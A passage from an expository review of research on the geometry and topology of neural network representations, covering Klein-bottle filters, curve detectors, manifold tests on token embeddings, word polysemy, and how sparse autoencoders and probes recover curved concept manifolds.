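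None of these results includes a void. The closest match to the Klein bottle is the three circles in the colour networks, which correspond to the patches before the researchers added the slanted stripes. For VGG16, the published evidence is a set of graphs made with Mapper, a method that groups nearby points into overlapping clusters and draws a line between clusters that share points. A graph is one-dimensional, so it can show a loop but not whether a surface fills the loop or encloses a void.

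Some filters don't belong on the Klein bottle. In the networks without pooling (a step that shrinks the image between layers), the stronger of the two circles included more complicated patterns as well as ramps and stripes. VGG16 had unfamiliar filters in layers 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson mention bullseyes and crossed lines in its higher layers.

The density settings also give researchers a lot of freedom. In the colour networks, one circle appears at a stricter setting and three appear at a looser one. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson argue that without filtering, a few outliers can make the model useless. That is a good reason to filter, but it doesn't determine how much to remove, and they kept between 10% and 50% of the data.

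Finding a circle of ramps among a network's filters doesn't show that the filters form a Klein bottle, because such a circle can also lie on many other surfaces, including a sphere or a torus. Later descriptions sometimes overstate this evidence. *Topological Deep Learning* (Love, Filippenko and colleagues, 2021) says that the weights of trained networks often arrive at "these same Klein bottle patches", which is true of individual filters but doesn't establish what surface they form together.

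### From a surface in the data to a surface in the network

A layer can easily destroy the Klein bottle, even if all its filters lie on it. Suppose a layer has only the circle of ramps. All of these filters are weighted sums of two, one for x and one for y. The layer therefore gets just two numbers from each patch, which, apart from a positive factor, are

sin φ cos θ and sin φ sin θ

Every stripe gives zero for both, so all the stripes map to one point. The other patches fill a disc around that point, with the ramps on the rim. The data would then form a closed surface while the activations formed a disc.

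Real layers also have other filters, which can preserve what the ramps lose. But density filtering removes many of them before anyone examines the shape. In the MNIST experiment, it removed 70% of the first layer's filters.

A first layer with random weights can also preserve the Klein bottle, because any nine filters keep all the information in a patch if none is a weighted sum of the others. Finding a Klein bottle in the first layer's activations would therefore be weak evidence of what the network learned. A more informative experiment would compute patches from the formula, feed them to a trained and an untrained network, and compare the Betti numbers of the activations layer by layer.

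Most follow-up work has instead built the surface into networks. Love and colleagues took filters from points on the Klein bottle and held them fixed during training. They report that these networks learned faster and from less data, and did better on new datasets, than ordinary convolutional networks. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) describes the same approach and calls the filters "Gabor-Klein filters". These experiments suggest that ramps and stripes are useful for vision, but they can't show that a network would learn the Klein bottle without having it built in.

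Language models have no direct counterpart to these filters. The online post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* states that raw weights and activations from language models yield limited insight. It applies Mapper to the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 and describes a three-step progression of related phrases and a Y-shaped branch, but no closed surface.

### Detectors for curves

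Vision networks also respond to orientation on a larger scale. Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that respond to curves of different orientations, but there were gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting dictionary vectors with artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some vectors matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

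Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two detectors for one curve each and a third for both. As Gorton increased the penalty for using many vectors, the detector for both curves became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests that the neuron combines two separate features.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and did not compute any topology. As with the weekdays, detectors tuned to angles around a circle don't establish that the circle is continuous. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes similar curve detectors in another kind of network, vision transformers, and measures their responses to curves at varying angles.

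In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether the InceptionV1 detectors belong to one shape. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder, but with small groups of directions, called blocks, as its basic units instead of single directions. One block responded to curves of every orientation. As the researchers rotated an artificial curve through 360°, the block's contribution to the activation traced a closed curve.

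They split this curve into waves. The wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the two-cycle wave for 18% and the three-cycle wave for 12%. The two-cycle wave is the same for a curve in an image and its upside-down copy, which may explain why some neurons in the network respond the same way to both. The one-cycle wave gives each orientation its own position, so the closed curve doesn't cross itself.

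This is better evidence for a continuous circle than we have for weekdays, because the researchers could show the network any intermediate orientation. But it is evidence for a single closed curve, not a closed surface. The activations also had to return to their starting point, because rotating the image by 360° gives the same image and therefore the same activation.

Fel and colleagues also applied their method to DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without labels. They allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, but the blocks used only about three on average. This number counts the directions a block uses, which can exceed the intrinsic dimension, as with the character-count curve. The orientation circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but its first three waves alone need six directions.

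### Why orientation closes up

Unlike age or temperature, orientation is physically cyclic, because an object that keeps turning returns to where it started. A vision network gets this cycle directly from its inputs, whereas a language model has to learn the cycle of the months from text.

The second angle of the Klein bottle closes for a different reason. The profile mixes a ramp and a stripe, each of which can be positive or negative, and at a fixed contrast the possible mixtures form a circle. Love and colleagues name rotation and black-white reversal as the model's symmetries, and few concepts have two such symmetries.

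Other visual quantities usually have limits, even when they vary together with orientation. For example, a family of thin curves can vary in both orientation and curvature. The curves flatten into straight lines, which look the same after half a turn, so the family forms a Möbius band. Its one edge consists of the most tightly bent curves.

Varying the direction of light also gives a surface with an edge. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun around them, at elevations from 15° to 90°, and found a block in DINOv3 that followed the brightness of the scene. The sun's compass direction is cyclic, and all directions meet when the sun is overhead, so the sun's positions form a dome with its edge at 15°. A dome is topologically a disc.

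## The whole vocabulary: do token embeddings form a manifold

In every case so far, a researcher chose which family of concepts to study. Nobody has a list of everything a network represents, but a language model comes with a complete list of its tokens, and anyone with the model's weights can read their embeddings. This makes the vocabulary the easiest place to test whether a manifold extends beyond a single family.

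Tokens are only a stand-in for concepts, though. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens include punctuation, spaces and fragments such as "aunder" and "uddled". One token can have several meanings, and one concept, such as a polar bear, can take several tokens. A token's embedding is also the same in every context, so the shape of the embeddings describes the network's input rather than what it computes from a sentence. And tokens are discrete, like the weekdays, so any continuous shape has to include points between them.

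### Reading a dimension from the number of neighbours

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the area around every token in four open-weights language models. Their method relies on how quickly a ball fills up as it grows. If you double its radius, it holds about twice as many points on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. In symbols,

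N(r) ≈ C rᵈ, so log N(r) ≈ log C + d log r

where N(r) is the number of tokens within distance r of the chosen token, and C depends on how densely the tokens are packed. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of token embeddings.
2. For each token, count the others within a small radius, then within larger ones.
3. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius, and read the dimension from the slope.
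4. Look for a change of slope that a manifold forbids, and reject the manifold at that token if the p-value is below 0.001.

For example, a token with 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2 has a slope of log 4 / log 2 = 2, the slope expected on a surface. The formula applies only to balls smaller than the manifold's reach, because a larger ball can include a separate part of the manifold.

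Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis that leaves room for noise. On a long strip of paper two centimetres wide, a ball with a radius of half a centimetre, centred on the midline, contains a disc of paper, so the slope is 2. If the radius is a metre, the area of paper inside the ball grows roughly in proportion to the radius, so the slope is close to 1. The strip is a simple fiber bundle, a space made by attaching a copy of one shape (the fiber, here a short segment) to every point of another (the base, here a long line). For tokens, the base might be meaning and the fiber might be noise of the same kind around each meaning.

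Robinson and colleagues prove that on a smooth fiber bundle, the slope can fall but not rise as the ball grows, as long as the ball stays smaller than the reach. The slope does rise if the dimension differs from place to place. For a ball centered on a thread that hangs from a sheet, for example, the slope is 1 until the ball touches the sheet and then increases. Manifolds, with or without an edge, are also fiber bundles, so a token that fails the fiber bundle test is stronger evidence of irregularity than one that fails only the manifold test.

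If a token passes the test, that doesn't show that the embeddings form a manifold around it, and Robinson and colleagues call this outcome "uninformative". For example, two flat sheets that touch at a single point don't form a manifold there, but a ball of radius r centred on that point contains an area of 2πr² instead of πr². This doubles the count at every radius but leaves the slope at 2, so the point passes.

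### Four vocabularies

The four models were GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. Each dimension column below gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over the tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the fiber bundle test | Dimension at smaller radii | Dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
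| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The tokens that fail the manifold test include "Xan", "chemist" and "laughable" in GPT-2, "clojure" and "Leopold" in Llemma, "CV" and "monitor" in Mistral, and "psychotic" and "1990" in Pythia. No weekday, month or colour is on any of the lists of failures, but passing the test isn't evidence that those words lie on a manifold.

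The dimension estimates are better evidence against a closed surface than the failures are. On a surface, every token would have a slope of 2. The medians range from 48 to 4,096 at smaller radii and from 5 to 14 at larger ones, and only Pythia has a lower quartile of 2. The estimates also vary widely within three of the four models. Robinson and colleagues conclude from this variation alone that none of the vocabularies is a manifold as a whole, because a manifold has the same dimension everywhere. A looser definition would allow separate pieces with different dimensions, but no single surface would cover them.

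The largest estimates are not reliable as exact numbers. At a slope of 389, a ball in GPT-2 would need to grow by only 2.8% to go from containing one neighbour to containing the entire vocabulary. At a slope of 4,096, the length of Llemma's token embeddings, growth of 0.25% would be enough. Slopes this steep mean that many tokens are at nearly the same distance from the central token, as happens when points scatter in many directions. They don't show that 32,016 tokens fill a 4,096-dimensional space.

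The dimension also depends on the type of token. Robinson and colleagues' conference poster shows a histogram of dimension estimates with several peaks. One peak contains numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, another contains single English words, and another is mostly word fragments. We therefore can't learn much about any one family of concepts from a typical dimension for the whole vocabulary.

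### How many failures would chance produce?

About one token in a thousand fails the test, although the abstract describes the failures as frequent. The test's threshold is also one in a thousand, so if the p-values were correct for single tokens, chance alone could produce about 50 failures each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral. The test found 68 in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia, 33 in Llemma and 40 in Mistral.

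Robinson and colleagues say they corrected their p-values for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no failures, and the match with one in a thousand is a coincidence in all four models. If it covers only the tests at each token, most of the failures could be false alarms.

Even then, some of the p-values would be too small to dismiss. Across the four models, 48 are below 0.0001, while chance would produce about 16. If we limit the risk of any false alarm to 5% per vocabulary, seven tokens still fail the manifold test: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. Of the 23 failures of the fiber bundle test, only the one for "Xan" would remain.

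A control experiment could settle the question. A researcher could draw 50,000 artificial tokens from a known smooth manifold, run the same program on them and count the failures. The calculation takes about 12 hours per model on a desktop computer.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some tokens are irregular because they come from words with more than one meaning or grammatical role. "Affect" and "monitor", for example, can each be a noun or a verb. They also note that "aunder" can become "launder", which can apply to clothes or money, and that "wins" can become "winsome". These examples are weak evidence without a comparison, because many ordinary words have several meanings and a fragment can usually be part of several words. Other tokens on the lists, such as "laughable" and "Malaysian", have little ambiguity.

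Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, so if ambiguity caused the irregularities, the same words should tend to fail in both. But no English word fails in both, and "monitor" fails only in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to each model's training, though false alarms would also produce unrelated lists of failing words.

### Tight folds and uneven sampling

A real change of slope still doesn't prove that the space has a singularity, a point where no smooth manifold fits. Suppose you fold a large sheet of paper back over itself in a smooth bend, so that two layers lie a distance h apart. Around a point far from the bend, a ball of radius r contains

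πr² for r below h, and π(2r² − h²) for r above h

The slope jumps from 2 to 4 when the ball reaches the other layer, then falls back towards 2. The folded sheet is a manifold, but it fails the test if the researcher includes radii above h.

Now suppose two flat sheets in four-dimensional space meet at right angles at a single point. A ball centred at distance h from that point contains exactly the same areas as before, so the plot is identical. A count of neighbours therefore can't distinguish a tight fold from a true singularity. In this second example, the jump appears near the point of contact but not at it, so a word with two meanings might pass the test while its neighbours fail.

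The only protection is to keep the radius below the reach, which is h/2 for the folded sheet. Robinson and colleagues estimated a suitable radius by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a sharply curved manifold could still fit. Some manifold always fits, because a smooth curve with enough sharp bends can pass through every token in a vocabulary. The poster makes the narrower claim that the embeddings are not samples from "a low curvature manifold", which describes the result better than the paper's title.

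Uneven sampling can also look like a change of dimension. The formula N(r) ≈ C rᵈ assumes that tokens are about equally dense throughout the ball. Suppose the tokens on a flat surface are evenly spread near one token, but beyond a certain distance their density increases in proportion to their distance from that token. The slope then climbs from 2 towards 3, even though the surface is two-dimensional. Vocabularies consist largely of strings that are common in text, so there is little reason to expect them to cover any underlying shape evenly.

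### Do irregular tokens make the output unstable?

Robinson and colleagues argue that singularities among tokens carry over to sequences of tokens and then to the model's output. The step to sequences depends on a lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is too. Here X × Y is the set of all pairs with one member from X and one from Y.

The lemma holds for smooth manifolds, the only kind the tests concern, but not for topological manifolds in general. Setting every token in a sequence except one to a fixed value maps the space of sequences smoothly onto a copy of the token space inside it, and leaves every point of that copy where it was. The image of a smooth manifold under such a map is always a smooth manifold, so if the space of sequences were a smooth manifold, the token space would be too. The dogbone space, which R. H. Bing constructed in the 1950s, is a counterexample to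 the general lemma. It is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space.

The step to the output uses a theorem about generic transformers, meaning all except those with unusual combinations of weights. The theorem applies if the researcher collects m output tokens, where

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

Here w is the size of the model's context window in tokens, ℓ is the length of a token embedding, and d is the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains all the tokens. For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096, and 97 output tokens are enough when d = 48. GPT-2 would need 1,038 output tokens, but its context window holds only 1,024, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Pythia meets the condition and Llemma doesn't. All four models meet it with the estimates from larger radii.

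These values of d are medians, but a manifold that contains all the tokens must have at least the dimension of the tokens with the highest d. This may not matter for Mistral and Pythia. With their upper-quartile values of d, 220 and 235, they would need 441 and 471 output tokens, still well below 4,096.

The assumption that the weights are "generic" is a more serious limit, because training doesn't pick weights at random. The small networks that add modulo 59 learn to merge all pairs of numbers with the same sum. Even if their weights never merge two pairs exactly, the remaining difference can be too small to affect the answer.

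Robinson and colleagues also predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will likely get a less stable response than a prompt with the same meaning but no irregular token. They leave testing this to future experiments. The theorem doesn't imply the prediction, because a function's stability depends on how fast its output changes with its input, not on the shape of the set of inputs. For example, the height of a point on a figure eight changes no faster at the crossing than elsewhere.

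A singularity that survives also doesn't have to leave a word ambiguous. "The mole dug a tunnel" and "The mole leaked the files" are different points in the space of sequences, so a model can respond to them differently even if "mole" sits at a singularity. A fair test of the prediction would substitute synonyms in many prompts and compare the resulting changes for irregular tokens with those for equally common regular tokens.

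### Words with several meanings as pinched points

The idea that ambiguous words break a manifold comes from earlier work on word embeddings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, start from the word "mole", whose vector should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", although those two should be far apart. They imagine a space of meanings where each meaning has its own point. A word embedding has only one point for "mole", so it glues all the word's meanings together.

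They describe the result as a pinched manifold, which you make by choosing a finite number of points on a manifold and gluing some of them together. The neighbourhood of an ordinary point looks like a ball, while the neighbourhood of a word with k meanings looks like k balls joined at their centres. If you remove the central point, an ordinary neighbourhood of two or more dimensions stays in one piece, but a pinched one splits into k pieces. This test would detect the two touching sheets that the slope test misses at their point of contact.

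Jakubowski and colleagues turned this into a score, which they call topological polysemy:

1. Rescale all word vectors to length one.
2. Take the n nearest neighbours of a word and leave out the word itself.
3. Replace each neighbour with its direction from the word, which is a point on a sphere.
4. Run persistent homology on these points and record the distances at which separate pieces merge.
5. Add up the merging distances, apart from a constant factor.

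They trained word embeddings on a 65-million-word text collection with 127,151 distinct words, and compared the scores with human counts of the meanings of 100 ambiguous words. With 50 neighbours, the correlation was 0.424. For 62,049 words in the dictionary database WordNet, it was 0.085, so the score explained less than 1% of the variation. They attribute part of this drop to the small training text and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between meanings. The score had almost no correlation with word frequency, which matters because common words tend to have more meanings.

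A correlation of 0.424 is respectable for a method that uses no text beyond what went into the embedding. But the score depends on how scattered the neighbours are as well as on how many pieces they form. If 50 neighbours form two tight bunches, 48 of the merging distances are short and one is long, so the total is small. A single loose cloud can have 49 fairly long merging distances and a much higher total. The published examples look more like loose clouds. "Reap" has two meanings and scores 26.7, while "house" has fourteen and scores 29.0, just 9% more.

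Jakubowski and colleagues also applied the idea to a 2010 competition task, in which a program must sort 8,915 uses of the 100 words by meaning. They grouped each word's neighbours into clusters, then assigned each use to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text. The score was the product of two standard measures of agreement with human sorting. Their best version scored 0.0735, slightly below the 0.0782 of the best system they compared it with.

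This shows that a word's neighbours contain useful information about its meanings, but not that those meanings meet at a pinch. Pinching is a property of arbitrarily small neighbourhoods, and the best version used 5,000 neighbours per word, or 4% of the vocabulary. With 500 neighbours, the same clustering method scored 0.0400.

Separate groups of neighbours could also arise because the vector for "mole" might be a weighted average of its meanings, which would place it in the empty space between spies and small mammals. Its neighbours would then fall into groups in different directions, as they would around a pinch, but the groups would not touch. "Mole" would be an isolated point, and the regions on either side could each be smooth. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the nearest neighbours for each meaning keep getting closer to the word as the vocabulary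 grows.

### Activations across the layers

Jakubowski and colleagues expected polysemy to cause less trouble in models that use context. A language model can give "mole" different activations in different sentences, which can undo any pinch in the token embeddings. So the activations in later layers could form a smooth set even if the token embeddings have singularities. But there are other reasons to doubt that those activations form a closed surface.

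The first problem is that their dimension appears too high for a surface. Mabrok's nearest-neighbour estimates peaked at about 19 to 30 in the middle layers, and this method is very unlikely to give 20 for a surface. If points are evenly scattered in d dimensions, the median ratio of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest is 2^(1/d). The second-nearest neighbour is therefore typically 41% farther away than the nearest on a surface, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions.

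The rise towards the middle layers probably comes from context. A smooth function can't increase the dimension of a set, and the feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so they can't add dimensions to the set of activations they receive. Attention can, because it brings in information from other tokens. The later fall may happen because the model discards information it doesn't need to predict the next token, though changes in noise or sampling could also lower the estimates.

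These numbers don't rule out a surface for one concept family. If the activations for stars were arranged on a sphere, for example, varied sentences would scatter them off it in many directions. An estimator that uses only nearest neighbours would then mostly measure the scatter. But a model that gives every activation two coordinates would have to treat nearly all the effects of context as noise.

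The other problem is that the holes seem to change. In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2026) gave language models sentences from natural text and summarised the topological complexity of each resulting cloud of vectors with a measure called perforation. They tracked perforation through the layers of GPT-style transformers and over training. They also compared transformers with gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

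The recurrent networks had the more complex topology. Their perforation also changed in a pattern that was common to natural languages and absent from artificially generated data. This contrast makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the network's design or the measurement method, but it doesn't show which property of language is responsible.

Layers that merge no points preserve the Betti numbers of a closed surface, so a real change in those numbers would mean that some layer merges points or that a fixed surface is the wrong model. A measured change is weaker evidence, because a layer that stretches the cloud unevenly can open or fill apparent holes in the sample without changing the underlying shape. The lower complexity of transformers isn't evidence of a closed surface, because a flat disc and a solid 20-dimensional ball both have no holes, and neither is a closed surface.

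## Many concepts at once: sums of manifolds and how they are found

A sentence rarely involves only one concept. "It was cold that Tuesday in March" contains a temperature, a weekday and a month, and a language model represents all three in the same list of numbers, called an activation. Temperatures, weekdays and months might each form a curve on their own, but the activations for such sentences would have a different shape, because each one combines all three.

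### Adding manifolds together

Bhalla and colleagues describe the combination as a sum, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the families i in S

Here x is the activation and S is the small set of families active for that input. The point mᵢ lies on the manifold of family i, such as the point for Tuesday, and the map fᵢ places it in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero, so each term is a strength multiplied by a fixed direction. (The definition requires compact manifolds, so strictly each ray must stop at some maximum strength.) Bhalla and colleagues use the sum as a model they can analyse exactly, and don't claim that real networks follow it.

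*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a related sum for DINO, a family of vision models. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, so its possible outputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. A layer adds the outputs of its heads, and a sum of convex regions is also convex. If activations filled the whole combined region, they would form a solid, not a closed surface. But they may occupy only a thin part of it, so this account doesn't exclude circles or spheres.

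### Counting dimensions

Suppose weekdays and months each form a continuous circle, and the two circles lie in separate planes. An activation that contains both is

x = (cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

where θ gives the day and φ the month. Every pair of angles gives a different point, so the activations form a torus, which is a closed surface. Adding the hour of the day as a third circle adds a third angle, and the set becomes three-dimensional.

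| Parts of the sum | Shape | Dimension | Closed surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| two circles in separate planes | torus | 2 | yes |
| two equal circles in the same plane | disc | 2 | no, it has a rim |
| a circle and a segment, in separate subspaces | tube | 2 | no, it has two rims |
| three circles in separate planes | three-dimensional torus | 3 | no |
| a circle and a sphere, in separate subspaces | three-dimensional manifold | 3 | no |

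Even the first row gives a torus only if both circles are continuous. If weekdays are seven separate clusters, as the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B suggests, combining them with a circle of months gives seven separate circles rather than a surface. If each circle also varies in strength, it becomes a two-dimensional disc or cone, and two of them combined have four dimensions.

The families in a text also change from one sentence to the next. When a sentence mentions a day but no month, the last two coordinates are zero, and the activation lies on a circle some distance from the torus. If each of two families can be present or absent, the set of possible activations consists of a torus, two circles and a point. If any four of 20 circular families are active at a time, the set consists of 4,845 four-dimensional pieces. Each piece is a manifold, but no single surface contains them all.

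This argument needs two kinds of independence. First, the subspaces of the active families must not overlap, or different combinations could land on the same point, as they do when two equal circles share a plane. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but only families that are active together need to be separate. A 4,096-dimensional space can't keep a thousand rings separate if each spans five dimensions, but it can keep ten separate.

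The second concerns the values. The hour hand and minute hand of a clock each move around a circle, but the hour hand's position determines the minute hand's, so the pairs of positions form only a closed curve on the torus. A looser connection doesn't reduce the dimension. March is usually colder than July, but both months have a range of temperatures, so month and temperature still need two coordinates.

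Mabrok's estimates of 19 to 30 dimensions for ordinary text are roughly what about two dozen independent quantities would produce. They would also fit many other accounts, so they only weakly support the additive model.

### How a sparse autoencoder stores a curve

If activations are sums of manifolds, researchers need a way to take the sums apart. Sparse autoencoders already split activations into sums, but of single directions, so a curve has to be assembled from several dictionary vectors. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. For a ring of months, they would look like this:

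- **Capture:** the same few vectors are active for every month, and their strengths change around the ring.
- **Shattering:** each month has its own vector, which is inactive for the others.
- **Dilution:** many vectors cover overlapping stretches of the ring, and several are active at each month.

Two vectors span the plane of a ring, but most sparse autoencoders allow only positive strengths, so two vectors can reach only the wedge between them. A ring centred on zero therefore needs at least three vectors.

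Bhalla and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with accurate reconstructions captures a manifold if its dictionary already contains k vectors that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and no two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a ring, where k = 2, the limit is 1/3. Twelve dictionary vectors spaced around the ring far exceed this limit, with a similarity of 0.87 between neighbours. They also replace the trained encoder with an idealised search for the right vectors. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible, but not that training leads to it.

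To see what training does, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, discs and segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary vectors on two million of these sums, and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

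The autoencoders shattered the shapes when few vectors were active, captured them when more were, and diluted them when there were more still. Bhalla and colleagues report the best capture at about four active vectors. This is puzzling because four of these shapes together need 10 or 11 dimensions on average, which four vectors can't span. Their measure of how cleanly the vectors divide into groups was best at 8 to 16 active vectors, closer to the expected 10 or 11.

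The benchmark is also easier than a real network because all 48 shapes together need about 126 dimensions, so they just fit into the 128 available. The benchmark therefore has no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, which requires the shapes to need more dimensions than the space has.

### What autoencoders do with Llama's activations

They then trained autoencoders of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each concept family, they added dictionary vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of vectors exceeded the number of dimensions the family occupies, so the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds instead of capturing them.

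To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some vectors that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one vector, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", that responds at the cold end of the range and another that responds to extreme heat.

Dilution explains why someone who inspects dictionary vectors one by one may never notice a curve, but it doesn't establish whether the curve is continuous. If seven vectors each respond to one weekday, the autoencoder may have divided a continuous ring, or the network may represent the weekdays as seven separate states.

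Bhalla and colleagues also compared autoencoders with one another. The autoencoders' individual vectors matched poorly, but their outputs for points on a single manifold matched well. This agreement is reassuring about the manifolds but not very surprising, because autoencoders that accurately reconstruct the same activations have to preserve the distances between those activations.

### Searching for groups without labels

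So far the researchers knew which family they were looking for. To search without labels, Bhalla and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors by when they are active. Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because two vectors may be active together only because each tends to accompany a third. They therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

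Each sᵢ is +1 if vector i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the vector is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between vectors i and j after accounting for all the others. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, because its vectors are active together. Shattering should give negative couplings, because each vector excludes the others, and dilution should give a mixture. The search therefore groups vectors with strong couplings of either sign, then keeps the groups whose activity is concentrated in a few principal components.

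On the artificial data, the groups matched the 48 shapes, and reconstructions from each group resembled the original circles, spheres and tori. So the method can recover closed surfaces when they exist and the data are clean.

On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues first checked nine vectors, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three families, as did a simpler measure of how often one vector is active when another is. Similarity between the vectors' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday ring, did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to select the vectors.

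The full search recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody was looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is the best answer so far to the complaint that researchers find only the manifolds they expect. But Bhalla and colleagues did not steer the model along this new shape or test its topology. They also don't report how many groups the search produced or how many looked like curves.

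A group found this way may not be a manifold. Breeds of dog tend to exclude one another in a sentence, so their vectors could have strong negative couplings even if the breeds have no order and nothing lies between them. The last step of the search also favours low-dimensional groups, and three vectors can't span more than three dimensions, whatever they represent.

Bhalla and colleagues call the search a workaround, because many vectors respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. Fel and colleagues instead build the grouping into the autoencoder, with blocks of directions that match the additive model's low-dimensional parts. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even if a block is large enough to hold a concept, training may not put the whole concept there. It helps with this problem by reintroducing some labels, using annotated objects in images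 to guide the blocks.

### Probing for one manifold in a mixture

Modell keeps the labels but doesn't fix in advance how the activations depend on them. Where a standard linear probe for release dates predicts only the year itself, Modell's probe also looks for the functions of the year that are easiest to predict. It chooses a smooth function f, weights w and a constant b to make the average of

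(f(z) − w·x − b)²

as small as possible, where z is the year and x the activation. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, which excludes the useless solution of predicting a constant. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, a third uncorrelated with both, and so on. Finally, a regression finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function, and the estimated curve is

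φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

This relies on the proof in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2025) that a manifold's shape determines which functions a weighted sum can read from it.

The method separates the year from everything else by assuming that the two are independent. If they are, the average activation for works from 1975 is the curve's point for 1975 plus a constant, the same for every year. Lists of songs, films and books may not satisfy this assumption. If the share of films rises over the decades, for example, the difference between a film and a song becomes part of the estimated curve of time.

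Modell used 29,503 works and 17,381 places in the United States, fitting the probe on half of each list and testing it on the other half. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the first function for works was almost the year itself. After he rotated the first five functions to make them easier to interpret, each picked out a period of one or more decades. The activations predicted these rotated functions with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44, so the works scatter widely around the curve. For places, many of the rotated functions picked out single states.

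He then used the curve to steer the model. For 1,400 works, he took the activation at the end of the title, added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year, and recorded which year the model gave as the release date. This made years near the target more likely. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade, and disappeared by layer 20. The model could still complete the prompt with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

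This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but weaker evidence that it uses the curve, because an activation pushed by 100 times the curve's vector is no longer near the curve. Modell also added the target year without removing the original one, so the altered activation contained two dates.

### Comparing rival shapes for the same data

A researcher who looks only for a circle can't learn whether a line would have fitted as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the question into a contest. For each candidate shape they wrote down the ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every pair of values, such as two dates on a circle. They then found the linear map W from the activations to three dimensions that best reproduced those distances, and scored it on new examples by its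 stress:

stress = Σ ( |Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of zero is a perfect fit. The candidates were a line, a half-circle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters at equal distances from one another.

The prompts described three people and when each did something, followed by a question about which of them fitted a description. The best shape for dates was usually a circle. For lengths of time and for frequencies, such as "every 3 weeks", it was a line with a logarithmic scale. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the logarithmic scale may have resulted from their choice of logarithmically spaced values. The results were similar across several models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

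The shape also changed with the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the same dates formed a circle at the date token and clusters at the end of the prompt. The manifold of dates therefore depends on the token and the question, as well as on the model and the layer.

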